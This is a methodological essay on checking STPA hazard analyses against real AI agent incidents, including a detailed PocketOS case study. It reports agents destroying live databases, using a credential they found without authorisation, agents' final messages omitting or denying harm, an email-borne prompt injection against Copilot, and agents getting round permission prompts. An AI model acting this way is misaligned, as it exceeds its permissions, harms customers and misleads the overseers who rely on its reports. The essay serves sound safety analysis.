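An analyst comparing an incident with an STPA analysis needs to know why the loss happened, but a news story usually establishes only what was lost. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) group the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.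 They use "cognitive" for observable flaws in behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

They then set out what evidence an investigator would need to tell these causes apart. For a comparison with STPA, four items matter most.

- **Logs.** These should hold everything that went into the model and everything that came out, including the results of tool calls. They show whether the agent had correct feedback when it gave the harmful command.
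- **Permissions.** A report should list the tools and credentials the agent had and explain how it got them. An access token that the user supplied and one that the agent found in a file point to different causes.
- **Instructions in force.** These include the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests and any later changes. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent disobeyed an order or never received one.
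- **Timing.** Timestamps show whether a warning or a stop order came before the harmful command or after it.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) shows how much an agent's permissions and instructions can affect how an analyst should interpret a failure. It covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents sometimes went beyond their instructions. The institute had turned internet access on and the developers' safety filters off to measure the models' full capabilities, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. An analyst who knew only that the agents got online during a test might conclude that they had broken out of their sandboxes, and record the failure of a barrier that did not exist.

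Public evidence is sometimes not enough to determine the cause of a failure. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These would be different loss scenarios with different remedies, and determining which one occurred would require logs that Microsoft has not published.

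Most incident records have similar gaps. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the field for what tools the agent could use is blank in all 487 records, and in 390 of them the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that neither of their repositories records how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm. Logs may not be kept for long either. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing.

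In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) marked each of their labels "known" or "potential" because outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI failure. About half of the labels for their first 41 incidents were "potential". The same two words work well for agent failures if each cause is marked separately, because a report may establish which command the agent sent but not why.

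The choice of source also matters. Wang, Alam and colleagues traced 253 incident records to the most detailed account they could find and had to correct 76 of them, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. In two cases the detailed account contradicted the record. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

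One study chose its incidents by ranking a company's own post-mortem highest, then a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news alone. This order is sensible, but a company also has an interest in how its failures are explained. After reports that an Amazon coding agent had caused an outage at the company's cloud business, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Those explanations could both be true. When accounts conflict, the record should include each of them.

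### Why a confession is weak evidence

Agents that have destroyed something often give a striking account afterwards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues quote Replit's coding agent, which wiped a customer's production database in July 2025: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." The agent in the PocketOS case wrote, "I violated every principle I was given".

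These statements may not explain why the agent acted as it did. The model generates them after the event, in reply to a question, and usually has only the conversation so far to work from. That conversation contains a rule and a deletion, and an apology that connects the two is a natural way to continue the text, whether or not the rule influenced the agent when it sent the command. Ezell and colleagues note that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

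Agents' accounts can also be wrong about plain facts. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

For a comparison with STPA, the main danger of relying on an agent's confession is putting the failure in the wrong class. "I broke the rule" describes a bad decision made despite correct feedback. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions, and it found none in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before acting. In 64 sessions, a tool had already returned output that showed the hazard, which fits a bad decision. In the other 100, no tool output had shown it, so these look more like problems with feedback. A confession can still help investigators decide what to look for in the logs, where they can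 check its claims about what the agent did, but they shouldn't rely on it to explain why.

### Replaying an incident

Investigators can also rebuild an incident and see whether it happens again. Wang, Alam and colleagues do this with a system called ROGUE-AI, which treats each report as a claim that a certain hazard in the environment causes an agent with a certain task to do more harm. They build one test environment with the hazard and a matched control without it, then run agents in both.

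For the Replit case, the agent has to fix a search feature in a demonstration app during a code freeze. The ordinary way to check the fix is to run the app's tests, but the tests share a database with the live site and recreate one of its tables, which wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database can cause such a deletion even when the agent does not intend to delete anything.

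AI agents did most of the work of finding the reports and building the tests, while ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred. The tests were 108 replays of 96 incidents. Depending on the model, the tested agents repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

Of the 108 replays, 89% reproduced the reported harm, but the standard was lenient, since a single harmful session was enough for a replay to count. The five current models met that standard in 57 replays. The other 39 successes came later, from older or weaker models or after changes to the test. Only 32 replays showed a statistically clear difference between the hazard and the control.

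The method can also separate causes from circumstances. In one experiment, each tool output came with a note describing the hazard and its consequence, and only one session in 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in harm. When a note of the same length didn't mention the hazard, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98% across the five models. Comparisons like this are much better evidence of why agents fail than a confession is.

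A replay still can't prove what happened in the original incident. Reports rarely name the exact model, and the people building the replay must guess any other missing details. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, only six of the rebuilds agreed with the first version on whether the harm recurred. The setting also matters. In the Replit replay, two commercial coding agents asked for permission and did no damage in any of their six sessions. A report may be correct even if no replay reproduces the harm. For most of the 12 cases that never reproduced, the published accounts leave out what led the agent to the harmful step.

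A successful replay can considerably strengthen the case for a "potential" cause, but somebody has to look at the original logs before the cause counts as "known".

### Choosing the failures

An analyst should set the rules for including a failure before reading the analyses. Someone who knows that Carlucci and colleagues left the timing cell for shell commands empty in their table could easily look for a failure that belongs there, or avoid one. An analyst who has already read the analyses should use rules that leave little room for choice and publish the list of rejected cases.

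For a comparison with STPA, workable rules would be these:

- A language model chose and made a tool call that contributed to the harm.
- A real person or organisation suffered the consequence, even if the agent was taking part in a test at the time.
- At least one account comes from somebody with direct knowledge, such as the company, an investigator or the victim.
- The accounts identify the command, what it acted on and the access that made it possible.

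These rules favour companies that publish detailed accounts, which limits what we can conclude from any coverage figure. If too many cases qualify, we can select from them in a fixed order. Wang, Alam and colleagues grouped their incidents by setting and cause, and took one or two from each group, starting with the strongest evidence. This stops a common type of failure from filling the sample, but the sample then can't show how common each type is.

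Each case also needs two dates, one for the failure and one for when it became public. The Amazon outage happened in December 2025, and press coverage followed in 2026. An analyst who finished an STPA analysis between those dates could not have read about the outage, so a match would count as a prediction even though the failure came first. Later accounts need dates too, because a post-mortem may reveal a cause that wasn't in the first news story.

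Finally, the analyst breaks each failure into causal elements. To sort incidents, Wang, Alam and colleagues assign each a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. An STPA comparison needs the other causes too, since the decision may be only the last of several things that went wrong. In the invented shop, a label like "wrong target" would describe the deletion but omit whoever issued the access token.

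The Replit failure has at least four elements:

- The agent's development work used the live site's database.
- The agent held credentials that could change live data.
- It acted against repeated instructions to change nothing without permission.
- Nobody had to approve each command.

A fifth element, that the task seemed to need a change to the database, is only "potential". These elements are separate because somebody could have changed any one of them without changing the others. For example, Replit could have required approval for deletions while keeping the shared database. The analyst should finish this list before looking for matches. An analysis that anticipates only the missing approval would get full marks if that were the only element listed, but one in four if all the known elements were listed.

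## How to decide whether an analysis anticipated a failure

Once the causal elements of a failure are on paper, the comparison with an STPA analysis goes in this order:

1. Save one dated version of the analysis and use no other.
2. Look up each causal element among the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
3. Give the element one of four verdicts.
4. Ask whether the constraint behind the matching entry would have stopped the event.

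*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists comparisons with reported hazards as one way to check whether a method identifies every cause. The main difficulty is that people who already know how a failure happened can find it in almost any text. Most of the matching rules are meant to make that harder.

### Fixing the version

Papers can change after they first appear. Mylius's analysis became public in June 2025, but a later version is dated 4 September 2025. Replit's agent wiped its customer's database in July, between the two versions. If a row in the September version fits that failure, it counts as foresight only if the June version already had it. The coder (the person who assigns the verdicts) should therefore keep a copy of the version in use and check any earlier version for the relevant rows.

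Published analyses also leave things out. Mylius's paper is a demonstration, so it prints only four of the 18 hazards and gives unsafe control actions for only four of at least 24 commands. A failure that fits none of the printed hazards might fit one of the other 14, so calling it a miss would be unfair.

A similar problem arises with the roughly 250 loss scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues merged into 35 types. The detailed scenarios would have made a better test, because merging them removed much of the context that a match depends on. One of them may have described a deletion in the wrong database, but readers have only the 35 types. Carlucci and colleagues also say that their STPA covers only a subset of the unsafe control actions that a full application would produce. A miss therefore counts against the published analysis, but it is much weaker evidence that a company using the same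 method on its own systems would miss the failure too.

### The four verdicts

The coder starts at the top of this list and stops at the first verdict that applies.

- **Anticipated:** an unsafe control action or loss scenario names the controller, the action and the context.
- **Covered only in general:** a listed loss or hazard includes the element, but nothing more specific does.
- **Missed inside the structure:** the model has the controller and the control action, but neither a listed hazard nor anything more specific covers the element.
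- **Outside the structure:** the element depended on a controller, process or path that the model leaves out.

Coverage is the share of elements that get the verdict "anticipated".

The order matters because some elements fit two descriptions. For example, if nobody reviews an agent's old credentials, the analysis may have left the reviewer out of its model but still listed a hazard about excessive permissions that covers the result. The coder marks that element "covered only in general" and notes the missing reviewer.

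The standard for matching an element of a failure to a loss should be stricter than for matching it to a hazard. The coding-agent analysis lists damage to the company's reputation as a loss, and nearly any failure that reaches the news causes such damage. If that were enough for a match, the analysis would seem to have anticipated every element of those failures. An element should match a loss only when it is itself an instance of that loss. Few causes meet this standard.

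Suppose the invented shop's move to a new table goes wrong at a company like the one Carlucci and colleagues model, where an outside firm hosts the database.

| Causal element | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| After the engineer cancelled the job, the agent wrote a "repair" script, which a scheduled job then ran on the remaining records. | The agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task. | Anticipated |
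| The company had tested the agent on writing software but never on moving a database. | H-5: the problem lies beyond the agent's validated range. | Covered only in general |
| The agent deleted the old table, as the engineer had asked, but before the copy had finished. | None | Missed inside the structure |
| The hosting firm's nightly backup had been failing for a week. | None | Outside the structure |

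The last two verdicts are open to argument. The early deletion was a problem with the order of the commands. H-2 (no effective independent check) and H-6 (the agent works too fast for its overseers) describe the lack of a check on the command, which would be a separate causal element, though someone could argue that either one covers the deletion. In the backup case, no dependency blocked the rollback, because there was nothing to roll back to. Someone could still argue that this falls under H-8, which concerns dependencies that prevent a safe rollback.

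Some elements are conditions rather than commands, such as a credential that gives access to too many systems. The coder has to restate each of these as something a controller did or failed to do. For example, a controller issued the credential, or could have reduced its permissions and didn't.

Real failures rarely happen in exactly the kind of company an analysis describes, so the coder also has to match the people and systems in the failure to roles in the model. For example, whoever gives the agent its task can count as the engineer. If a person or system in the failure has no reasonable counterpart in the model, the verdict is "outside the structure". The analysts may have drawn a narrow boundary on purpose, so this verdict doesn't imply that they made a mistake, but a company that relied on the analysis would still have had no warning of the failure.

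### Whether the constraint would have stopped it

A match shows that someone thought of the problem, but the analysis is only useful if acting on it would have helped. The coder should ask what would have changed if the company had enforced, as written, the constraints linked to the matching entry.

In the shop, the row about writing code after a cancelled task is linked to H-2, H-6 and H-8. The constraints for H-6 deal with slow detection, and those for H-8 deal with obstacles to rollback and shutdown. Neither set would have made much difference, because the engineer noticed the problem and cancelled the job without obstruction. The constraint for H-2 would have helped, because it requires an independent check before the agent's output enters the company's codebase or infrastructure, so somebody would have had to look at the repair script before it ran.

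The agent's lack of testing on databases matched only a general hazard, but that hazard has the strongest constraint. It requires the company to define the agent's validated range and never give it a task outside that range. Had the company followed it, the agent would not have been given the job. Since a general hazard can have a constraint that would have prevented the failure, the coder should record separately how closely the hazard matched and whether the constraint would have worked.

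Some constraints would have prevented every failure by definition. The one for H-4 requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times, so whenever an agent gets past its safeguards, someone can say afterwards that the company broke the constraint. The coder should therefore give credit only when someone could have checked beforehand whether the company was meeting the constraint. An engineer can compare an agent's permissions with its task at any time, but it is much harder to know whether safeguards match or exceed a model's capabilities before the model gets past them.

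### Vague entries and decoys

H-1 (more permissions than the task requires) fits almost any agent failure. An entry such as "the agent runs a command after being told to stop" fits only failures in which someone told the agent to stop, which are probably a minority. A match with such an entry is therefore much stronger evidence that the analysis anticipated the failure than a match with H-1.

Even an entry that names a controller, an action and a context can be vague. In one row of Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, the engineer leaves an agent with more permissions than it needs. This formally anticipates nearly every over-broad credential, but it adds little to H-1 because it doesn't identify which credential is dangerous or how the agent might come across it.

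Long lists make this worse because each additional entry is another chance of a match. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* suggests that the results of two versions of STPA could be compared partly by their numbers of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Those counts are a reasonable measure of output, but an analyst can raise them by adding rows of any quality. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank their entries, because ranking would need data that companies haven't published. Readers therefore can't tell which few of the many warnings they thought most likely to come true.

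A decoy test can show how strongly a match supports the claim that the analysis anticipated a failure. The coder compares the analysis with both real failures and decoys, which are failures that never happened or have nothing to do with the system. If an entry matches decoys as often as it matches real failures, its matches are weak evidence of foresight.

Suppose there are 20 real causal elements and 20 decoys. An entry about excessive permissions fits 15 of the real elements and 14 of the decoys, so its hit rates are 75% and 70%, a ratio of about 1.1. An entry about ignoring a stop order fits four real elements and one decoy, a ratio of 4. The permissions entry has more matches, but almost all of them would be expected by chance. With so few decoys, these ratios are rough, but they are good enough to identify the worst entries.

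When an unsafe control action or loss scenario fails the test, any element that depends only on it drops from "anticipated" to "covered only in general" and no longer counts towards coverage.

Choosing decoys is the hard part. An invented failure may be one that could easily happen, and a good analysis should cover it, so counting that match against the analysis would penalize a correct prediction. Failures from unrelated systems avoid this problem, but they may be too easy to tell apart from real agent failures. For example, an infusion pump repeating a dose will match very little in an analysis of a coding agent, although it would fit H-6 fairly well if the nurse couldn't react in time.

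A better decoy keeps the agent and the command but changes the context. The real element might be that the agent deleted the old table before the copy had finished. In the decoy, the agent deletes it after the copy has finished, although the engineer had asked it to keep the table. Both are plausible failures, but they need different remedies. The entry "the agent deletes important data" fits both, while an entry about deleting the table before the copy is complete fits only the real one. The decoy is meant to test how precisely an entry identifies what happened, so it doesn't matter that the decoy could also occur one day.

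The coder should see the real elements and the decoys in one shuffled list, without company names or dates. This won't fully hide a famous failure from someone who follows the news, so it helps to choose a coder who doesn't.

### Hindsight

Only a failure that became public after the analysis was written can test foresight. An earlier failure tests whether the analysts captured a problem they could already have known about. This is true even if they don't cite the failure, since they may still have read about it. Reports of it may also have been in the training data of the language model that Carlucci and colleagues used to draft their loss scenarios.

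The same failure can therefore test foresight in one analysis and only capture in another. The PocketOS deletion can test foresight in the analyses by Barrett and colleagues and by Doshi and colleagues, because they came out before it. It can test only capture in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, which came out afterward.

Results for failures that were already known when the analysis was written should be kept separate from results for new ones. An analysis deserves little credit for including a known failure, because that is easy to do. Missing a known failure is more serious than missing a new one, since the analysts could have looked it up, but it may be excusable if the failure was obscure or outside their stated scope.

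Hindsight affects the coder as well. A coder who has just read about a deleted database will see it in the phrase "harmful output". As a precaution, the coder can read the analysis before the failure reports and write down, for each entry, an example of something it would not cover. If the coder can't think of one, the entry is too vague to anticipate anything. The notes also make it harder to stretch an entry later to fit a failure.

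### Agreement between coders

Two people should each assign the verdicts without discussing them. Comparing their verdicts tests whether they judge the same text alike, which is different from testing whether two analysts would write the same analysis. *QUASA*, a checklist method for judging the quality of safety analyses, provides a precedent. Its developers had assessors judge the same analysis independently to test how far they agreed.

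The simplest measure is the share of elements on which the coders agree, but some agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder judges 20 elements and calls nine anticipated (0.45), seven covered only in general (0.35), three missed inside the structure (0.15) and one missed outside it (0.05). If both had assigned these verdicts at random, the chance of agreeing on any one element would be 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.35. The coders agree on 15 of the 20, or 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.62. A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they agreed on everything.

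A single kappa can hide the disagreements that matter most. In this example, up to four of the five disagreements could be about whether an element was anticipated. Each coder would then report coverage of 45%, but they would agree on only seven anticipated elements, or 35% coverage. Counting every element that either coder called anticipated would give 55%. So the coders should publish a table of each coder's verdict on each element, along with kappa.

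Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one verdict is very common. If each coder gives one verdict to 90% of the elements and a second verdict to the rest, they would agree on 82% of the elements by chance, so actual agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The low value is partly justified, because coders who nearly always say "covered only in general" haven't shown that they can recognise anything else.

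After calculating kappa, the coders can discuss their disagreements and settle on final verdicts, but they should keep the original ones. If they keep disagreeing about the same entry in the analysis, its wording is probably unclear.

The verdicts on real failures in the next three sections come from a single coder who knew the outcomes, so they have no kappa. Nobody has run a blind decoy test on them either, so readers have to judge each verdict by the reasoning given with it.

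### Earlier checks in other industries

Engineers have been comparing hazard analyses with real accidents for about forty years. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) examined two methods used in industry, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each part of a plant departed from its intended behaviour. Suokas had analysts study the same object independently, and compared each method's findings with those of other methods and with accident records.

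The methods Suokas studied produced a lot of valuable information but missed some obvious contributors to accidents. Suokas partly blamed their search procedures, which were closer to rules of thumb than to an algorithm. STPA's four fixed types of unsafe control action address part of that criticism, though choosing the controllers still takes judgement. Suokas used "coverage" for the comparison with other methods and "validity" for the comparison with accidents, so the coverage of agent failures is closer to what Suokas called validity.

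The nearest precedent for the matching procedure is a later study, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988). Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. For each contributor to an incident, they judged whether any of the four methods would have identified it in an analysis of the whole plant. Overall, they judged that 55% of contributors would have been identified, but this share varied a lot with the kind of contributor.

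| Part of the system | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |

They expected the methods to cover management and information factors mostly in general terms, and less often in terms specific to the incident. This is the distinction between "covered only in general" and "anticipated", and it mattered in practice. An analysis of agents could easily show the same pattern, with precise entries for commands and vague ones for the organisation around the agents.

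Suokas and Pyy judged what an analysis would have found, without a finished analysis of each plant to check. Someone who knows the accident can easily overestimate this, so 0.55 may be too high. With a frozen, published analysis, a reviewer can check whether a row is in the table instead of judging what the method would have found.

A study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, shows what can happen when the analysts know the answer. It compared several methods on digital control systems in nuclear plants. EPRI's team presented the results to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in September 2013, and the transcript is NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

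One example was a real event involving the pumps that supply cooling water to a plant's condenser. One of the control system's communication modules had failed, and technicians dropped a screw while replacing it. The screw shorted the backplane (the board that connects the modules) and disabled the other module, so half of the control system could no longer communicate with the other half. The valves were designed to close when they lost their signal, which cut off two running pumps. The plant needed four pumps at full power, so it shut down.

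EPRI's team first used failure modes and effects analysis, which assumes a failure in each component and traces its effects upwards. The analysts had decades of experience with it, but they did not list a failed backplane. "We could have, we should have and we would have, but we didn't," one of them told the committee. A fault tree, which works down from an unwanted event to its possible causes, then showed that losing certain pairs of control components could stop too many pumps.

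The team next tried HAZOP to see whether another method would find the event that the plant had reported. A facilitator from Rolls-Royce took them through it at least twice, and this time they identified the failed backplane. This shows that HAZOP can lead people to the cause, but it isn't good evidence that they would have found it in advance, because they knew what they were looking for and were on their third attempt at the same system. In addition, the trigger was a maintenance error, one of the kinds of contributor that Suokas and Pyy had found hardest to identify.

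Earlier in the same meeting, a committee member had pointed out that one of the example tables didn't consider valves opening when they shouldn't. EPRI's team replied that the examples were not fully developed and were meant to demonstrate the methods. Most published analyses of agents are also demonstrations, so the same caution applies to them.

EPRI's team also told the committee that STPA had found something the traditional methods missed, in an example where every component worked as designed. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a slide deck on STPA, describes EPRI's work on a different system, high-pressure coolant injection, as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. This study may be one of the comparisons behind Leveson and Thomas's claim that only STPA found certain accidents. If so, it is better evidence than the pump example,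 but the slide gives the study's question without the result.

The regulator, NRC, reports that its own staff used STPA to find real flaws in control-system designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is encouraging because other engineers can inspect a design flaw and confirm it. But the result doesn't show what share of all the flaws the staff found, or whether any flaw they found would have caused an accident.

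The same gap affects the pilot at Google. Mylius cites Falzone and Thomas (2021) for the claim that an analysis by two part-time engineers would have prevented at least four major incidents. To judge that result, we also need to know how many incidents the analysis would not have prevented, because four out of five would be a much better result than four out of 40. Google also says that STPA has uncovered unknown problems, which its engineers fixed before they could cause outages. If that is right, some of the method's best predictions will never appear in any incident record.

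Nuclear researchers have used simulators to test methods for predicting human error, so they didn't have to wait for a real accident or rely on what operators chose to report. NRC describes an international study in which real crews responded to simulated accidents at the Halden reactor simulator, so that researchers could assess how well different methods modelled the crews' behaviour. In a follow-up at an American plant's simulator, NRC again compared the methods' predictions with what the crews did.

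The same design would suit LLM agents. Analysts could write an STPA of a new test environment and seal it, and a separate team could then run agents there hundreds of times and list the failures. The replays by Wang, Alam and colleagues show that such environments are practical to build. But they start from published incidents, which the analysts might recognise, so a blind trial would need hazards that nobody had reported yet.

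## Destructive tool actions: deleted data and damaged systems

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The database was on a storage volume (in effect, a rented disk) at the cloud provider Railway, and the agent deleted the whole volume with a single request. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day that the deletion took nine seconds, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X as lifeof_jer.

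### How PocketOS lost its database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* retells Crane's account. The agent was working in staging when a credential failed. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold live data, and the deletion also removed the backups stored with it. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect a car.

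Railway has confirmed part of this. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), the agent used a long-lived token that it found on a developer's machine, and the token worked for the whole account. Railway also confirms that its API deleted volumes immediately, although customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the request. The request identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so it does not show whether the data is live.

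Railway's staff knew that the API and the website handled deletion differently. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer asks Railway to restore a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. The reply has no exact date, but Railway had changed this rule by 1 May, so the employee must have written it before the PocketOS deletion or soon after.

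It is less clear whether PocketOS's own backups were deleted or only hidden, so the element is "potential". Crane says they were deleted with the volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a data centre failure, and it told Live Science that it keeps user backups as well. It also planned to change its website so that backups would no longer look unavailable.

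Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Live Science was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic. The explanation of what the agent had read and why it deleted a volume therefore comes from Crane and from the agent's own confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

Incident databases can miss later developments in a case like this. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery. The entry also lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS serves car rental firms. An analyst who relied on this entry could easily record the data loss as permanent.

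### Six causes and their closest matches

PocketOS's people and systems partly fit the model by Carlucci and colleagues, although PocketOS is not an AI developer. Whoever gave the agent its task counts as the engineer, and Cursor counts as the coding agent. Railway has no counterpart in the model. The codes in this table are the labels from their analysis, where UCA means an unsafe control action and GLS means a general type of loss scenario.

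| Causal element | Who reports it | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential for staging did not work. | Crane | None | Missed inside the structure |
| The agent looked for another credential and used it. | Crane; Railway confirms that it used a token it had found | UCA-7.1: the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task | Anticipated |
| A token for the whole account was in a file that the agent could read. | Crane and Railway | UCA-3.1: the engineer does not change permissions that exceed the task | Anticipated |
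| The agent deleted a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. | Crane; Railway confirms the deletion | UCA-7.1 | Anticipated |
| Railway's API carried out the deletion with no delay or confirmation. | Crane; Railway confirms that there was no delay | None | Outside the structure |
| The backups were on the same volume. | Crane | None | Outside the structure |

The analysis anticipated three of the six elements. Crane also says that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. The table leaves these rules out because the next section covers instructions that agents did not follow.

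The failed credential belongs in the list of causes because the agent might never have looked for a token if its own had worked. In the model, the engineer can change the agent's permissions. The table has rows for permissions that are too broad and for unnecessary changes, but none for an agent whose access is broken.

The token is formally a good match for UCA-3.1, which includes the engineer, the permissions and the excess. In one scenario type that Carlucci and colleagues link to UCA-3.1, the engineer's usual screen doesn't show the excess, which fairly describes a forgotten token in a file. But UCA-3.1 fits almost any over-broad credential. A coder could also split this element in two, because narrowing the token's powers and moving the token are separate changes. Both halves would match UCA-3.1, so coverage would rise from three out of six to four out of seven even though the analysis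 was no more specific.

UCA-7.1 is also broad, since it covers both the search for a token and the deletion. If UCA-3.1 and UCA-7.1 both failed a decoy test, only the search for another credential would still count as anticipated, because a separate scenario type describes it.

That scenario type is GLS-33, in which the agent works around a restriction. The failed credential in staging was probably more a fault than a deliberate restriction, but it had the same effect on the agent. The table links GLS-33 only to an agent that fails to run a necessary command and to an engineer who changes permissions unnecessarily, not to UCA-7.1.

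The missing link matters because those two rows lead only to H-4 (safeguards that don't match the model's capabilities) and H-5 (problems beyond the agent's validated range). UCA-7.1 also leads to H-1, and the constraint for H-1 limits the agent's permissions to what its task needs. A company that started from the scenario most like the PocketOS deletion and followed the links would therefore miss the constraint most likely to prevent such a deletion.

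Carlucci and colleagues published after the deletion, so this case tests only capture. They don't cite PocketOS, but they had read about similar behaviour. Their list of sources describes agents at Anthropic that found credentials in /proc, a part of Linux that exposes details of running programs, and agents that got past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes. But none of their 35 scenario types describes an agent that finds a credential. This omission counts against the analysis more than the missing cloud provider does, because their own sources already described the behaviour.

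The verdict on the backups is the most arguable. H-8 is about dependencies in the deployment that prevent a safe rollback, and keeping a backup on the same disk as the data creates a dependency. However, the recovery constraint for H-8 concerns a company that can't roll back or shut down the AI system. Restoring customers' data is a different problem, and the model includes neither the data nor the firm that stores it. A more generous coder could choose "covered only in general", which would leave coverage unchanged.

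The table has no row for Railway's recovery of the data because the recovery limited the harm and didn't contribute to it. The recovery still supports STPA's practice of assuming the worst about anything outside the system boundary. An analyst who had removed the deletion from the analysis because Railway probably had a copy would have been relying on luck, since PocketOS had no control over Railway's disaster copies and, according to Tom's Hardware, Railway's first messages indicated that it couldn't recover the data.

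Two more specific rows would have predicted the failure much better:

- The agent uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task, after its own credential has failed.
- The agent deletes a storage volume while the live database is on it.

An analyst could reach both without knowing about PocketOS, the first by asking what an agent with a shell does when it is locked out, and the second by listing what the agent's commands can destroy.

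### A near match that should not count

In GLS-21, the engineer reduces the agent's permissions, but the agent keeps its old access through a stored token issued before the change. The PocketOS incident also involved an agent, a token and too much access, but those similarities aren't enough to count it as a match.

GLS-21 would describe this incident exactly if the engineer had taken away the agent's access to the live systems and the agent had then deleted the volume with a token it had been using since before the change. But the agent found the token, and there is no report that it had held the token earlier or that anyone had changed its permissions.

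The remedies also differ. The natural remedy for GLS-21 is to cancel old tokens whenever somebody changes the agent's permissions. That rule would not have protected PocketOS's database, because no permission change would have triggered the cancellation.

Rejecting GLS-21 doesn't change the table, because UCA-3.1 already matches the token. The rejection would matter if UCA-3.1 failed a decoy test. GLS-21 would then be the only specific entry left for the token, and a coder who accepted it would keep the verdict "anticipated" based on a scenario that didn't happen.

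### Whether the constraints would have helped

The constraint for H-1 is the most promising, but whether it would have prevented the deletion depends on what counts as the agent's permissions. If they include every credential the agent can reach, PocketOS had to keep powerful tokens off any machine where an agent works, and the deletion could not have happened this way. The company could have checked this beforehand by searching the developer's machine for tokens. If permissions include only what somebody deliberately gave the agent, the company could have met the constraint while the token was still in the file.

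Carlucci and colleagues don't say which interpretation they mean. They refer to permission to read, write and execute, and an agent that can read an unrelated file arguably has more permission than its task requires, so the wider interpretation is defensible. But a company in a hurry might well adopt the narrower one.

UCA-7.1 also leads to H-6, since nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds. One of the constraints for H-6 requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its outputs whenever it works faster than its overseers can react. Railway's own remedy is similar, as it now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours to give somebody time to notice. PocketOS couldn't have imposed that delay on Railway, but it could have put its own approval step between the agent and the API, so H-6 leads to a useful measure despite its general wording.

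### The two analyses that came before the deletion

For Barrett and colleagues and for Doshi and colleagues, PocketOS is a test of foresight. Neither analysis anticipated any of the six elements.

Barrett and colleagues model only human overseers as controllers, so their control structure excludes everything the agent did to Railway. It also omits credentials, cloud providers and backups, so it contains none of the six elements.

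Doshi and colleagues come slightly closer. They mention that their calendar agent could delete critical events, which covers the deletion in general terms if a calendar entry and a database count as the same kind of thing. The other five elements fall outside the structure because the calendar agent has three fixed tools and no shell.

Their proposed safeguard, software that checks each tool call against the tool's label, is more relevant than their list of harms. It could have stopped the agent from using a tool labelled as deleting volumes. But the command that Abdelwahab printed uses a general-purpose program for web requests, which can also fetch a weather forecast. With a label for that program, the safeguard would have to either allow almost everything or constantly interrupt the user.

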